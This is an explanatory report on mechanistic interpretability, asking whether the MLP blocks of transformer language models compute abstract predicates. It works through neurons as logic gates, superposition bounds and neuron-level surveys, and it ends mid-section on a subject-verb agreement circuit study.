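# Do higher-level predicates emerge inside the MLP blocks of trained language models?

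## What is a predicate, and what does an MLP block do?

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which stack many layers of the same shape. Each layer has an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. The rules these blocks follow come from training, which adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts well. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those rules are.

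In logic, a predicate is a condition that something can meet, such as "this names a city in Texas". One view is that language models come to sort text by predicates more abstract than the words in it. A long-standing suspicion is that they learn only shallow rules, in effect tallying which words tend to follow which others. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, call this the deflationary view and argue that research on the inside of these networks has made it hard to hold. The MLP blocks are an obvious place to look for abstract predicates, since they hold most of a typical transformer's weights.

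### Tokens, the residual stream and attention

A model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words, word fragments or special characters. A table of learned vectors then turns each token into a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta). That vector travels up through the layers, and every block on the way adds something to it. Researchers call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write it as a running sum:

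r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

Here r(i−1) is the stream that enters layer i, a(i) is what the attention block adds and m(i) is what the MLP block adds. Since blocks only add, whatever an early block writes stays in the stream unless a later block cancels it. This makes it easy to find information in the stream but hard to tell which block put it there. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

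Attention moves information between positions. An attention block consists of several heads. At each token, a head assigns a weight to that token and every earlier one, and the weights sum to one. The head then multiplies the vectors at those positions by a fixed matrix and adds the weighted sum of the results to the stream at the current token. In a prompt that ends "... containing Dallas is", attention can move information computed at "Dallas" to the position of "is". Since heads use no later tokens, the stream at any token depends only on the text up to that token.

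### The MLP block

The MLP block does not look at other positions at all. It applies the same weights to each position separately, taking in the vector x that stands there once attention has made its addition. For a plain block,

output = W_out · f(W_in · x + b)

The matrix W_in has one row for each hidden unit. Multiplying it by x gives each unit a weighted sum of the numbers in x, which is large when x points the same way as the unit's row. The bias b shifts each sum, which sets how strong the match must be to activate the unit. The nonlinearity f then acts on each sum separately. The simplest choice of f, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. W_out has one column for each hidden unit, and the block multiplies each column by its unit's value and adds up the results.

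The value of one hidden unit after f is a neuron. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, rewrite the formula one neuron at a time, which makes the division of labour plain:

output = Σ n_u · w_u, where n_u = f(v_u · x + b_u)

The more strongly the stream matches the pattern v_u, the more of the vector w_u neuron u writes back. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, so each block maps 4,096 numbers to a space three and a half times as wide and then back to 4,096.

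Without the nonlinearity f, W_in and W_out would collapse into a single matrix, and the block could only linearly recombine its input. In such a linear network, one could rotate the hidden units in any way and undo the rotation in the next matrix, so no unit would have a particular meaning. Because f acts on each unit separately, the next matrix generally can't undo such a rotation, which gives at least some reason to expect that a single neuron might represent something.

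Most current models use a gated block, in which each hidden unit takes two weighted sums of x, passes one of them through f, and multiplies the result by the other. The product can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so researchers often treat the positive and negative halves of a neuron's range as separate units, called neuron poles.

### Predicates, relations and stored associations

In this report, a predicate is a function that takes a token and the text before it and returns yes or no. For example, "names a city" returns yes for the last token of "the state containing Dallas" and no for the last token of "her brother Dallas".

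A network computes with numbers rather than true and false, so it can at best approximate a predicate with a number that is high when the condition holds and low when it doesn't. That number may be one neuron's value or the size of the stream's component along some direction. It can be wrong by staying low when the condition holds or by rising when it doesn't, and both errors matter for naming what a unit detects. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a unit that researchers at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, which responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to pictures of it. A detector for bridges or for famous landmarks would also respond to these, but this unit reaches its strongest values only for the Golden Gate Bridge, which rules out those broader descriptions.

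"Is a city" is a one-place predicate because it is true or false of a single thing. "Is the capital of" is a relation, which needs two things and holds of Austin and Texas in that order. An MLP block receives a single vector, so a relation most easily appears inside it with one place already filled. For example, filling the second place with Texas gives "is the capital of Texas", which is a one-place predicate.

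A stored association differs from both because it links one item to another and need not sort anything into kinds. For example, a model given the name Michael Jordan may retrieve basketball. Beckmann and Queloz similarly distinguish concepts, which gather many descriptions under one representation, from facts, which link concepts, and principles, which replace a list of facts with a compact rule.

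The difference matters because we can't tell from a correct answer which of these produced it. A model that completes the Dallas prompt with "Austin" might have first identified the state as Texas. Or it might have learned only that texts containing "capital", "state" and "Dallas" tend to continue with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports evidence of both processes operating in parallel in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

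### A ladder of predicates

Their prompt, "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", gives a convenient scale from surface to abstract.

| Condition | Where it holds in the prompt | Also holds for | Fails for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token is "Dallas" | at "Dallas" | "her brother Dallas" | "Houston" |
| It names a city | at "Dallas" | "the port of Oslo" | "her brother Dallas" |
| The city is in Texas | at "Dallas" | "the port of Houston" | "the Oregon town of Dallas" |
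| A state capital is wanted | at "is" | "Ohio lawmakers meet in" | "the largest city in Ohio is" |

A predicate is higher-level, or abstract, to the extent that it combines other predicates and holds across inputs that share no particular word or spelling. A network could approximate "names a city" with a long list of city tokens, and the list would look abstract on any test that used only famous cities. But it would wrongly count the name in "her brother Dallas" as a city, and it would miss a town it had not stored, even if the sentence plainly described it as a town. A test without such unfamiliar inputs gives little evidence of abstraction, because it can't distinguish a list from a general condition.

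Unlike the other rungs, "a state capital is wanted" is about the next token. It depends on the words "capital" and "state", which are several positions back, so attention has to carry their information forward before an MLP block at "is" can use it. Attention also has to carry the result "Texas" forward from "Dallas". Even if MLP blocks compute every rung, the ladder therefore also depends on attention.

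### Three claims in one

The idea that predicates emerge inside MLP blocks combines three claims:

- An MLP block can compute predicates that its input does not already carry.
- Training on enough data produces general predicates.
- Training on little data produces spurious ones, which fit the training examples by coincidence or correlation and fail on new text.

The block's output is a fixed function of its input x, so in one sense the block can't add information about the text, but it can change the form of that information. Suppose that no weighted sum of the numbers in x separates the tokens where a predicate holds from those where it fails, but some weighted sum of the block's output does. Then the block has made the predicate directly usable by the next layer, where every neuron begins by taking a weighted sum. The basic way to do this is to detect that two conditions hold together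 and put a threshold on the result.

For an example of a spurious predicate, suppose a small training set names Texas cities in every sentence about rodeos and nowhere else. "The city is in Texas" and "the text mentions a rodeo" then agree on every example. The training signal comes only from errors on those examples, so it cannot distinguish the two conditions. If the network learns the right one, something other than the data caused it to. The conditions differ only on sentences unlike those in the training set, such as "Houston has a large port", which names a Texas city but doesn't mention a rodeo.

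We can show that an MLP block's architecture allows it to compute a predicate by writing down suitable weights by hand. But a block that could represent "in Texas" may never learn to, so to find out what training produces, we have to study trained networks. The informative comparison is between networks trained on different amounts of data.

### What "emerge" can mean

People who say that a predicate emerges inside a block may mean that it can be read from the block's activity, that the block computes it, or that later layers use it. Each of these claims has its own test.

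Researchers read a predicate with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity to predict whether a condition holds. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates the idea with an imaginary network of three neurons, whose average activity over many texts about cats might be 0.8, 0 and 0.35. The line from zero to that point is a cat direction, and a new text scores high if its activity reaches far along it. Probes have to be simple because a powerful classifier could compute the predicate itself from simpler features, and its success would then not show that the network had computed it.

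A good probe score at a block's output does not show that the block computed the predicate, which may already have been in the residual stream for ten layers. Researchers can check by probing the stream just before and just after the block. This comparison can still mislead, because a block that only amplifies a faint signal from attention will also improve the probe's score. Researchers can also use ablation, which removes the contribution of the block or one of its neurons, and test whether the predicate can still be read in later layers. Setting a neuron to zero may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal operation, so Arora and colleagues mostly use mean ablation, which sets the neuron to its average value over a dataset.

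Steering is the usual causal test of whether later layers use a predicate. In Arora and colleagues' version, researchers fix a set of neurons at some multiple α of their normal values and observe the output. Setting α to zero removes the neurons' contribution, and a negative α reverses it. When Lindsey and colleagues lowered the units for Texas and raised those for California, the output changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento", so later layers must be using those units.

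Steering can also mislead, because it can push a unit to values that never occur in ordinary text. When researchers held the Golden Gate Bridge unit at ten times its normal maximum, the model said that it was the bridge. Such a response is weaker evidence about how the network handles ordinary text than a response within the unit's normal range. Ablation can instead miss a unit's role. If the network has a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" alongside the route through Texas, it may still answer correctly after the Texas units are removed, even though it normally uses them.

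In practice, a predicate can be present in one of these senses but not in another. A probe may detect a predicate that no later layer uses, and a neuron may have a large effect on the answer while only passing on information that attention supplied. Claims that a predicate emerges in one sense often rest on evidence for another.

### Neurons, features and superposition

Each of these tests has to be applied to some unit, which need not be a neuron. A feature is a direction or unit in the network's activity that represents one property of the input. Lindsey and colleagues concede that the concept is still "fuzzy", but it is useful because a property need not correspond to any single neuron. A circuit is a set of features, together with the links between them that produce a given behaviour.

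Researchers often find single neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated properties, which they call polysemantic. The leading explanation has been superposition, the packing of more features into a network than it has neurons or dimensions. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at exact right angles to each other, but it has room for vastly more at nearly right angles. If each feature takes one of these directions, and only a few features are active in any given text, the overlaps cause only tolerable errors. Each neuron then takes part in representing many features.

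Polysemantic neurons have been observed, but superposition is a hypothesis about why they occur. The properties that activate such a neuron may instead have something in common that the researcher has failed to see. Training pushes a network to tell inputs apart wherever that helps predict the next token, and the resulting conditions need not be ones that people have a word for.

A neuron in the image model InceptionV1 became a standard example of arbitrary mixing because it responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that it detects a pointed, V-shaped contour. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he reports that V-shaped flames and fox faces also activate it, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google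 DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's essay uses too loose a standard for saying that a neuron has a single meaning. His objection is fair in general, since a loose enough description will cover any set of examples.

The Dallas ladder is open to the same doubt, because people drew it up before looking inside any network. Arora and colleagues sorted neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct into groups for this prompt, and one of the two neurons in their "Dallas" group has the automatic description "primarily Houston". The description may be wrong, as automatic ones sometimes are, or the neuron may track something like "big Texas city", which is not on the ladder.

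## How can an MLP block compute a new predicate from existing ones?

With suitable weights and a suitable bias, a ReLU neuron can imitate the logical words "and", "or" and "not". Suppose the stream at one position carries m predicates, x₁ to xₘ, each equal to 1 where its condition holds and 0 where it fails. A neuron that gives each of them a weight of 1 and has a bias of −(m − 1) computes their conjunction:

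AND(x₁, ..., xₘ) = ReLU(x₁ + ... + xₘ − (m − 1))

If all m conditions hold, the sum is m and the neuron's value is 1. If one fails, the sum is m − 1 and the value is 0. If several fail, the number in brackets is negative and ReLU turns it into 0. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) and *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) both use the two-input version, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), as the building block.

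Negation takes a weight of −1 and a bias of 1, which gives 1 − x. For "or", a neuron can detect that none of the conditions holds, and the output weights can subtract its value from a constant:

OR(x₁, ..., xₘ) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − ... − xₘ)

One neuron can also combine plain and negated conditions. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1) is 1 only if x₁ and x₂ hold and x₃ fails. The bias determines how many conditions must hold. With ten inputs of weight 1 and a bias of −9, the neuron activates only if all ten hold, while with a bias of −6 it activates if at least seven do. The second bias suits a condition like "the text is about Texas", which has many typical clues, none of them necessary.

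### The Texas gate, with numbers

At the last token of the Dallas prompt, let x₁ represent "the text is about Texas" and x₂ "a state capital is wanted". The neuron's input weights point along the sum of the two predicates' directions, and its bias is −1. The Dallas prompt has inputs (1, 1), so the neuron's value is 1. For "the largest city in Texas is", the inputs are (1, 0) and the value is 0. A vaguer text might have inputs (0.6, 0.7), giving a value of 0.6 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.3.

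A token's final score is the dot product of the stream with that token's own vector. Suppose the neuron's output vector, which its value scales, has a dot product of 5 with the vector for "Austin". If later blocks change nothing, the neuron raises the score of "Austin" by 5 on the Dallas prompt, by 0 on the largest-city prompt and by 1.5 on the vague text. Probabilities depend exponentially on scores, so a rise of 5 multiplies the odds of "Austin" against a token with an unchanged score by e⁵, about 148. A rise of 1.5 multiplies them by about 4.5. (Real transformers also rescale the stream before scoring, which this leaves out.)

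A strict logic gate would round 0.6 and 0.7 up and return 1. The neuron returns 0.3 because ReLU outputs the amount by which its input exceeds the threshold. Two neurons can come closer to a step. With s = x₁ + x₂, the difference 10·ReLU(s − 1.4) − 10·ReLU(s − 1.5) is 0 up to s = 1.4 and 1 from s = 1.5 onwards. It still ramps between those values, and the vague text, with s = 1.3, now gets 0. Some slope is useful for training because training adjusts weights by following slopes, and a perfect step is flat almost everywhere.

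A worse problem is that the inputs can exceed 1. If a text is so strongly related to Texas that x₁ is 2 while x₂ is 0, the neuron's value is 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, the same as when both inputs are 1.

### What the threshold adds

The block may not have been needed. The sum x₁ + x₂ is 2 when both conditions hold and at most 1 otherwise, so a probe with a threshold of 1.5 could detect the conjunction in the stream before any neuron had computed it.

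Hänni and colleagues separate two senses of "linearly represented" that help here. In the weak sense, some direction exists along which every yes case scores higher than every no case. In the strong sense, some weighted sum plus a constant lands within a small error ε of 1 on every yes case and of 0 on every no case. The conjunction has only the weak kind before the block. Any weighted sum f, with or without a constant, satisfies

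f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(1,0) + f(0,1)

Before the MLP block, any linear readout f of two binary predicates x₁ and x₂ satisfies f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0). To compute their conjunction exactly, the left side would have to be 1 and the right side 0. The absolute errors over the four inputs must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more. Once a neuron computes the conjunction, a linear readout can recover it with zero error. "Exactly one of the two holds" is harder, because before the block even a threshold on a linear readout can't separate the true cases from the false ones. After the block, it equals x₁ + x₂ − 2·AND(x₁, x₂), which is linear in the two predicates and the neuron's output.

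Hänni and colleagues prove that an MLP layer can turn two strongly represented predicates into a strongly represented "and" or "or". If the predicates are merely separable, the gap between yes and no can be so small that no MLP layer makes even their "and" separable. So a block that makes a predicate strongly represented is useful to later layers, even if a probe could have found the predicate earlier.

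### Keys and values

In 2021 Geva and colleagues proposed interpreting the whole block as a key-value memory. In the sum Σ n_u · w_u, each neuron's input weights are a key, its output weights w_u are a value, and n_u is how well x matches the key. Unlike an ordinary lookup table, which returns the value for one matching key, the block matches many keys to different degrees and returns the weighted sum of their values.

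A model can answer as if it had computed a conjunction even though no neuron computes it. Suppose one neuron responds to "about Texas" and raises the score of every Texan city by 3, while another responds to "a state capital is wanted" and raises the score of every state capital by 3. "Austin" gains 6, while "Houston" and "Sacramento" gain 3 each, so "Austin" comes out about 20 times as likely as either, other things equal. A correct answer, even when both neurons causally affect it, is therefore weak evidence for a neuron that represents "the capital of Texas".

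### Gated blocks

For a neuron in a gated block, write g for its row of W_gate times x, and u for its row of W_up times x. Its value is

a = σ(g) × u

The function σ is a smooth version of ReLU, close to 0 for very negative g and close to g for large positive g. Multiplication acts as a kind of "and". Suppose g represents "about Texas" and u represents "a state capital is wanted". If we simplify σ to ReLU, the gated neuron compares with the plain one as follows.

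| Inputs (x₁, x₂) | Example | Plain neuron | Gated neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | the capital of Texas | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | the largest city in Texas | 0 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.7) | weak signs of both | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| (2, 0) | very Texan, no capital wanted | 1 | 0 |

The product removes the false alarm in the last row, because a zero on either side cancels the other side however large it is.

Since u can be negative, one neuron can also compute two related predicates, one for each sign of its activation. Suppose u is "a state capital is wanted" minus "a largest city is wanted", and the output vector raises "Austin" and lowers "Houston". A question about the capital of Texas gives a = 1, so the block adds the output vector. A question about the largest city in Texas gives a = −1, so the block subtracts the vector, which raises "Houston". Neither predicate becomes active unless the text is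 about Texas.

Which input direction does each pole respond to? For strong activations σ(g) is close to g, and then

a ≈ g·u = ¼(u + g)² − ¼(u − g)²

Here u + g is x times the row W_up + W_gate, and u − g is x times W_up − W_gate. The neuron is strongly positive when x lies far along the sum of its two rows, and strongly negative when x lies far along their difference, on the side where the gate is positive and u is negative. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) derives the same two directions from the slope of a, assuming that g and u are similar in size. In Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that most strong activations have a positive gate and that u is positive about as often as it is negative. For 300 sampled neurons, the average slope at high activations roughly matched the prediction.

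The approximation is of little use when the gate is negative. A moderately negative g makes σ(g) slightly negative, so if the other sum is also negative, the product can be a small positive value. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, describe a neuron in the last layer of the open model OLMo-7B whose output weights raise the score of "again". When both its sums are positive, they see no pattern in the texts. When both are negative, which happens on about 17% of tokens, its strongest activations come where "again" would fit, for example after "once". A researcher who collected only the neuron's largest positive values would have missed this pattern.

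### Stacking gates

All the neurons in a block receive the same x, so none of them can use another's result. A gate that depends on another gate's result must therefore be in a later block, which reads that result from the residual stream. For the Dallas prompt, one possible chain starts at the token "Dallas", where a gate detects that the word names the city and not a person. A later gate computes the "or" of the Texan cities and writes "in Texas". Attention carries that to the position of "is", where a still later gate combines it with "a state capital is wanted".

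Depth and width can substitute for each other, but replacing depth with width can take many more neurons. A single block can compute any Boolean function of m predicates by using one neuron for each combination of their values and adding up the outputs for the combinations that make the function true. For 20 predicates, this takes 1,048,576 neurons, more than twice the 458,752 in all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

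Because of this trade, a network can also save neurons by forming intermediate predicates. Suppose a model has to answer three kinds of question (capital, largest city, governor) about the state a given city is in, for 30 cities in each of 50 states. With one gate per pair of city and question, it needs 4,500 neurons. If it first computes "in state s", it needs 50 "or" gates and then 150 "and" gates, 200 in total. The saving grows with the number of cities and kinds of question in the data, but it does not prove that training finds the solution with fewer neurons.

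### One position at a time

However many layers the transformer has, the gates need attention to bring in information from other positions. Li and Cotterell turn this into an exact theorem for an idealised transformer that uses ordinary soft attention and, like real hardware, stores every number with fixed precision. The model has no positional information except that each token can attend only to tokens strictly before it.

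They prove that such transformers can recognise exactly the sets of strings definable in PFO²[<], the past fragment of first-order logic with two variables. Its formulas describe positions in the text using only the variables x and y. The basic statements are "the token at x is a" and "y comes before x". Longer formulas combine these using "and", "or", "not" and "there is an earlier position y such that". A variable can be reused once its earlier value is no longer needed, so two variables are enough to express "there is a c, before it a b, and before that an a".

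The proof divides the labour between the two kinds of block:

- **MLP blocks** contribute "and", "or" and "not". With fixed precision, a vector can take only finitely many values, so for any output one can list the input vectors that produce it. That list is a long "or" over conditions at a single position. In the other direction, the gates ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and 1 − x supply the logical words.
- **Attention** contributes "there is an earlier position such that". For a predicate ψ, a head spreads its weight evenly over the earlier positions where ψ holds and copies back a 1 if there are any.

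If too many earlier positions match, each one's share of the attention weight rounds to zero and the head fails to detect any match. To fix this, an MLP block marks the positions where ψ holds and the head has detected an earlier match. Only a limited number of positions can be marked, because the head fails once there are too many matches. A second attention layer then checks for the marks, and an MLP gate takes the "or" of the two attention results.

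*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) restates the result in terms of automata without loops. The intuition is that a position keeps what it has stored for later attention, so once a statement of the form "there was an earlier token such that ..." becomes true, it remains true for the rest of the text.

Li and Cotterell also trained transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. For each language that the logic can define, such as "contains an a and, somewhere later, a b", at least one training run reached 100% accuracy. For "contains an a immediately followed by a b", the best run reached only 62.1%. The logic can't define this language, because saying that two tokens are adjacent means saying that no third position lies between them, which takes a third variable.

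Actual language models do get position information, so they can detect adjacency. Most use rotary encodings (RoPE), which rotate the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on position. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (Jerad, Svete et al., 2026) shows that the usual version lets attention look back a fixed number of tokens, within limits set by numerical precision. If the rotations repeat with a fixed period, the model can also test conditions such as "this position is even". These additions change which earlier tokens attention can pick out, but the MLP block still processes each position separately.

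The only built-in relation between two positions is therefore their order. Any other relation between positions x and y has to break down into facts about x, facts about y and which comes first. For example, "some earlier token names the state that this city lies in" becomes "the city is in Ohio and an earlier token is 'Ohio', or the city is in Texas and an earlier token is 'Texas'", and so on for the other states. The MLP block receives a one-place predicate of the city token.

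In a second route, attention first copies both items into the stream at one position. The block could then store the relation as a list of pairs, with a gate for each. For at least one relation, sameness, a gated block can work without a list, so it can also compare items the model has never seen paired. For the usual choices of σ, σ(p) − σ(−p) = p exactly, so two gated neurons can compute the product p·q of any two numbers in the stream. If two items each occupy 100 directions, 200 neurons give the dot product of their vectors, which is high when the items are alike. The architecture allows this, but trained networks may not do anything like it.

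The theorem is also of limited use for questions about abstraction. In a finite vocabulary, every predicate of a single token is equivalent to a list of tokens, so the logic can't distinguish "names a city" from a list of city names. The architecture doesn't favour abstract rules over shallow ones either. *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* (Svete and Cotterell, 2024) proves that transformers with hard or sparse attention can reproduce any model that predicts the next word from only the last few words. For a model that looks at the last three words, three attention heads are enough to fetch them.

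### How many predicates fit into one block?

If each neuron computes one conjunction, the 14,336 neurons in an MLP block of Llama 3.1 8B can cover every pair among at most 169 predicates. A thousand predicates have 499,500 pairs. Hänni and colleagues ask how few neurons can compute the conjunctions of all pairs at once, a task they call universal AND, and find that each neuron can help compute many conjunctions if few predicates are active at a time.

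In their construction, each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it activates when at least two of its inputs are active. To find out whether x₁ and x₂ both hold, the next layer averages the neurons that happen to connect to both. Suppose there are 1,000 predicates, 14,336 neurons, and a 5% chance of each connection. About 36 neurons then connect to any given pair. The average value of those neurons depends on how many predicates are active in total:

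| Predicates active in total | Neither of the pair active | One active | Both active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.05 |
| 50 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

With three active predicates, the average works as a conjunction. Most neurons have at most one active input and stay at zero, so a neuron's activity is good evidence that both predicates in a pair are active. With fifty active predicates, a typical neuron has two or three active inputs whether or not the pair is active. Nearly all the neurons are then above their threshold, where ReLU passes its input through unchanged, so the average rises by nearly equal steps, as a plain sum would. Sparsity keeps the neurons near the threshold, the only place where they compute anything a sum can't.

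If each of the m predicates has its own input line, and the number of active inputs and the error are fixed, the required width grows only as a power of log m. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the width grows as √m up to logarithmic factors according to the paper's theorem, but as m^(2/3) according to its abstract. Both widths are far below the m²/2 neurons needed to give each pair its own neuron. *Compressed Computation* (2025) identifies the neurons as the bottleneck in this task and notes that sparse inputs let a network use the same weights for unrelated calculations.

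A network usually needs only a particular set of conjunctions, though. Adler and Shavit (2024) prove a limit for that case in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, using a counting argument. Each of m′ conjunctions could be any of about m²/2 pairs, so it takes on the order of log m′ bits to specify each one, and m′·log m′ bits for all of them. The weights have to store those bits. A network with n neurons and n × n weights can store on the order of n² bits, so it needs at least about √(m′·log m′) neurons. Equivalently, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n new predicates. The proof also covers networks that make some errors.

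For 14,336 neurons, n²/log n is roughly 15 to 20 million, ignoring a constant that the theorem leaves open. That is about a thousand times the number of neurons, but far below the number of sparse features the same neurons could represent without computing them, since representing m′ features can take as few as log m′ neurons. Universal AND can exceed the limit on computation because it is a single fixed task, so the block does not have to store a choice of pairs. The weights that read the block's output encode that choice instead.

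Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to their limit. It needs on the order of √m′·log m′ neurons and makes no errors, provided that the number of active inputs stays constant. When no input appears in too many conjunctions, the construction assigns the conjunctions small, overlapping groups of neurons and routes both inputs of each conjunction to its group.

The guarantee weakens by a factor of order v·2ᵛ·log m when v inputs are active. Even without the logarithm, this factor is 24 for three inputs and 10,240 for ten. In the Llama 3.1 8B transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski examine (sparse networks that imitate an MLP block), about 52 features are active per token. The designers choose that number, so it is only a rough guide to the model itself. With around 50 active features, these constructions guarantee nothing useful for a block of realistic size. The lower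 bound doesn't depend on these constructions, and real networks may use methods that handle many active features better.

There is some reason to think that such sharing occurs without anyone designing it. Adler and Shavit report that later work found their routing scheme in toy networks after ordinary training. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough MLP with random weights represents all pairwise conjunctions of sparse inputs in the strong sense. A probe that finds a conjunction in the output of a wide trained block might therefore also find it with random weights, so a fair test runs the same probe on an untrained copy of the block.

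## What do single MLP neurons respond to?

Gates built by hand show what an MLP block could compute. To find out what training has produced, researchers usually run a lot of text through a model, collect the passages where one neuron's activation is highest, and look for what they have in common. For years this method made most neurons look hard to understand. In 2026 several groups challenged that view, partly by testing neurons in other ways.

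### Early surveys, 2021 to 2023

Geva and colleagues, who proposed the key-value interpretation in 2021, also ran one of the first surveys of what single neurons respond to. They studied a 16-layer transformer with 4,096 neurons per layer, trained on Wikipedia text. They picked ten random neurons from each layer and retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each one most strongly. Annotators then wrote down every pattern that occurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, with an average of 3.6.

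In layers 1 to 9 most patterns were shallow, and the sentence beginnings that activated a neuron often ended in the same word. From layer 10 upwards most patterns were semantic. For example, a neuron in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", while one in layer 16 responded to text about television shows. Deleting the last word also affected neurons in upper layers less, as one would expect if they respond to more than that word. These results fit the idea that neurons respond to more abstract features in later layers, but a pattern only had to appear in three of 25 sentence beginnings to count. The average of 3.6 patterns per neuron could also mean that neurons respond to unrelated things.

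In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting from a condition and searching for neurons that track it. For more than 100 conditions in seven open models, they trained probes that could use only a few neurons, sometimes just one. In the middle layers, single neurons often tracked a condition well. One activated on French text and almost nowhere else. "The text is in French" is above the bottom of the ladder because it holds across passages that share no word, although a long list of French words would approximate it quite well.

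In early layers, by contrast, one neuron responded to many unrelated n-grams (short runs of adjacent tokens). A probe that used several such neurons could still detect a phrase like "social security". If each neuron responds to that phrase and to a different set of others, the sum of their activations is high only on the phrase they share. Superposition predicts this arrangement, in which a group of neurons represents the predicate together.

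Also in 2023, OpenAI automated the process for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. GPT-4 read the passages that activated a neuron most strongly and wrote a short description. A second run of GPT-4 used only that description to guess the neuron's value at each token of some text, and the score measured how well the guesses tracked the real values. About 1.7% of neurons scored above 0.7, which corresponds to explaining roughly half of the variation. That test text included the passages that activated the neuron most strongly. On randomly chosen text alone, only 0.2% of neurons scored above 0.7.

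Anthropic's study of a small one-layer model in the same year was no more encouraging. According to Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 points, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Results like these led much of the field to train separate networks that re-express a layer's activity in new units.

### The trouble with the strongest examples

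Geva and colleagues and OpenAI both inferred what a neuron responds to from the text that activated it most strongly. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues reported what they called an interpretability illusion in BERT, an early language model from Google. They found the sentences that most activated a given unit in each of several text collections. The top sentences from one collection often seemed to share a clear theme, but the same unit's top sentences from another collection shared a different one. Each collection covers only a narrow range of possible English, so its top sentences can resemble one another for reasons that have little to do with the unit.

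Their units were coordinates of the vector that BERT outputs at each token. No nonlinearity acts on these coordinates one at a time, so there was less reason to expect each to have a single meaning than there is for the hidden units of an MLP block. But the sampling problem applies to MLP neurons too. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technologies of that era. In a collection of text that never mentions the Titanic, the passages that activate it most might all be about steam engines, and a researcher could reasonably label it a steam-engine neuron.

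In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, a 2024 study of image models, Oikarinen and Weng found that a neuron's very highest activations account for only a small percentage of its causal effect on the output. Lower activations often came from very different images, which the strongest examples did not reliably predict. They proposed describing a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts.

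A newer language model result seems to conflict with this. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model whose MLP blocks each consist of many smaller networks, only a few of which run on any token. They removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each pass through the model, and its loss (average prediction error) rose by only 2.9%. They conclude that neurons have most of their influence when their values are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

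The two findings are compatible because the top 3% of activations includes far more than the most extreme ones. For a neuron that processes 10 billion tokens, the top 3% is 300 million tokens, and a researcher who reads the top twenty passages sees almost none of them. So a neuron's strong activations can account for most of its effect even if the most extreme ones contribute very little. Researchers who want to find out what condition a neuron tracks should therefore sample from the whole strong range. The weak range can matter as well. In Tigges and colleagues' experiment, bringing back "double-negative" activations, where both of a gated neuron's sums are negative, restored reasoning. Gerstner and Schütze's "again" neuron had its only visible pattern in double-negative activations.

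### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

One can also ask which neurons a particular behaviour depends on, without first saying what any of them means. Arora and colleagues did this for agreement between subject and verb in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The model reads the beginning of a sentence and must prefer the right form of the next verb. The benchmark has four sentence types, and together they defeat the simplest shortcuts:

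| Beginning of sentence | Right verb | "Agree with the first noun" | "Agree with the nearest noun" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | right | right |
| The athlete that the managers | like | wrong | right |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | right | wrong |
| The secretary near the cars | has | right | wrong |

Each sentence is paired with one whose subject is switched between singular and plural, such as "The parent" for "The parents". For each type, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs to rank the neurons by importance, took the top k as the circuit, and tested it on 40 other pairs.

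They measured a circuit C by its faithfulness. Let m be the score of the right verb form minus the score of the wrong one, averaged over the test sentences. Then

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

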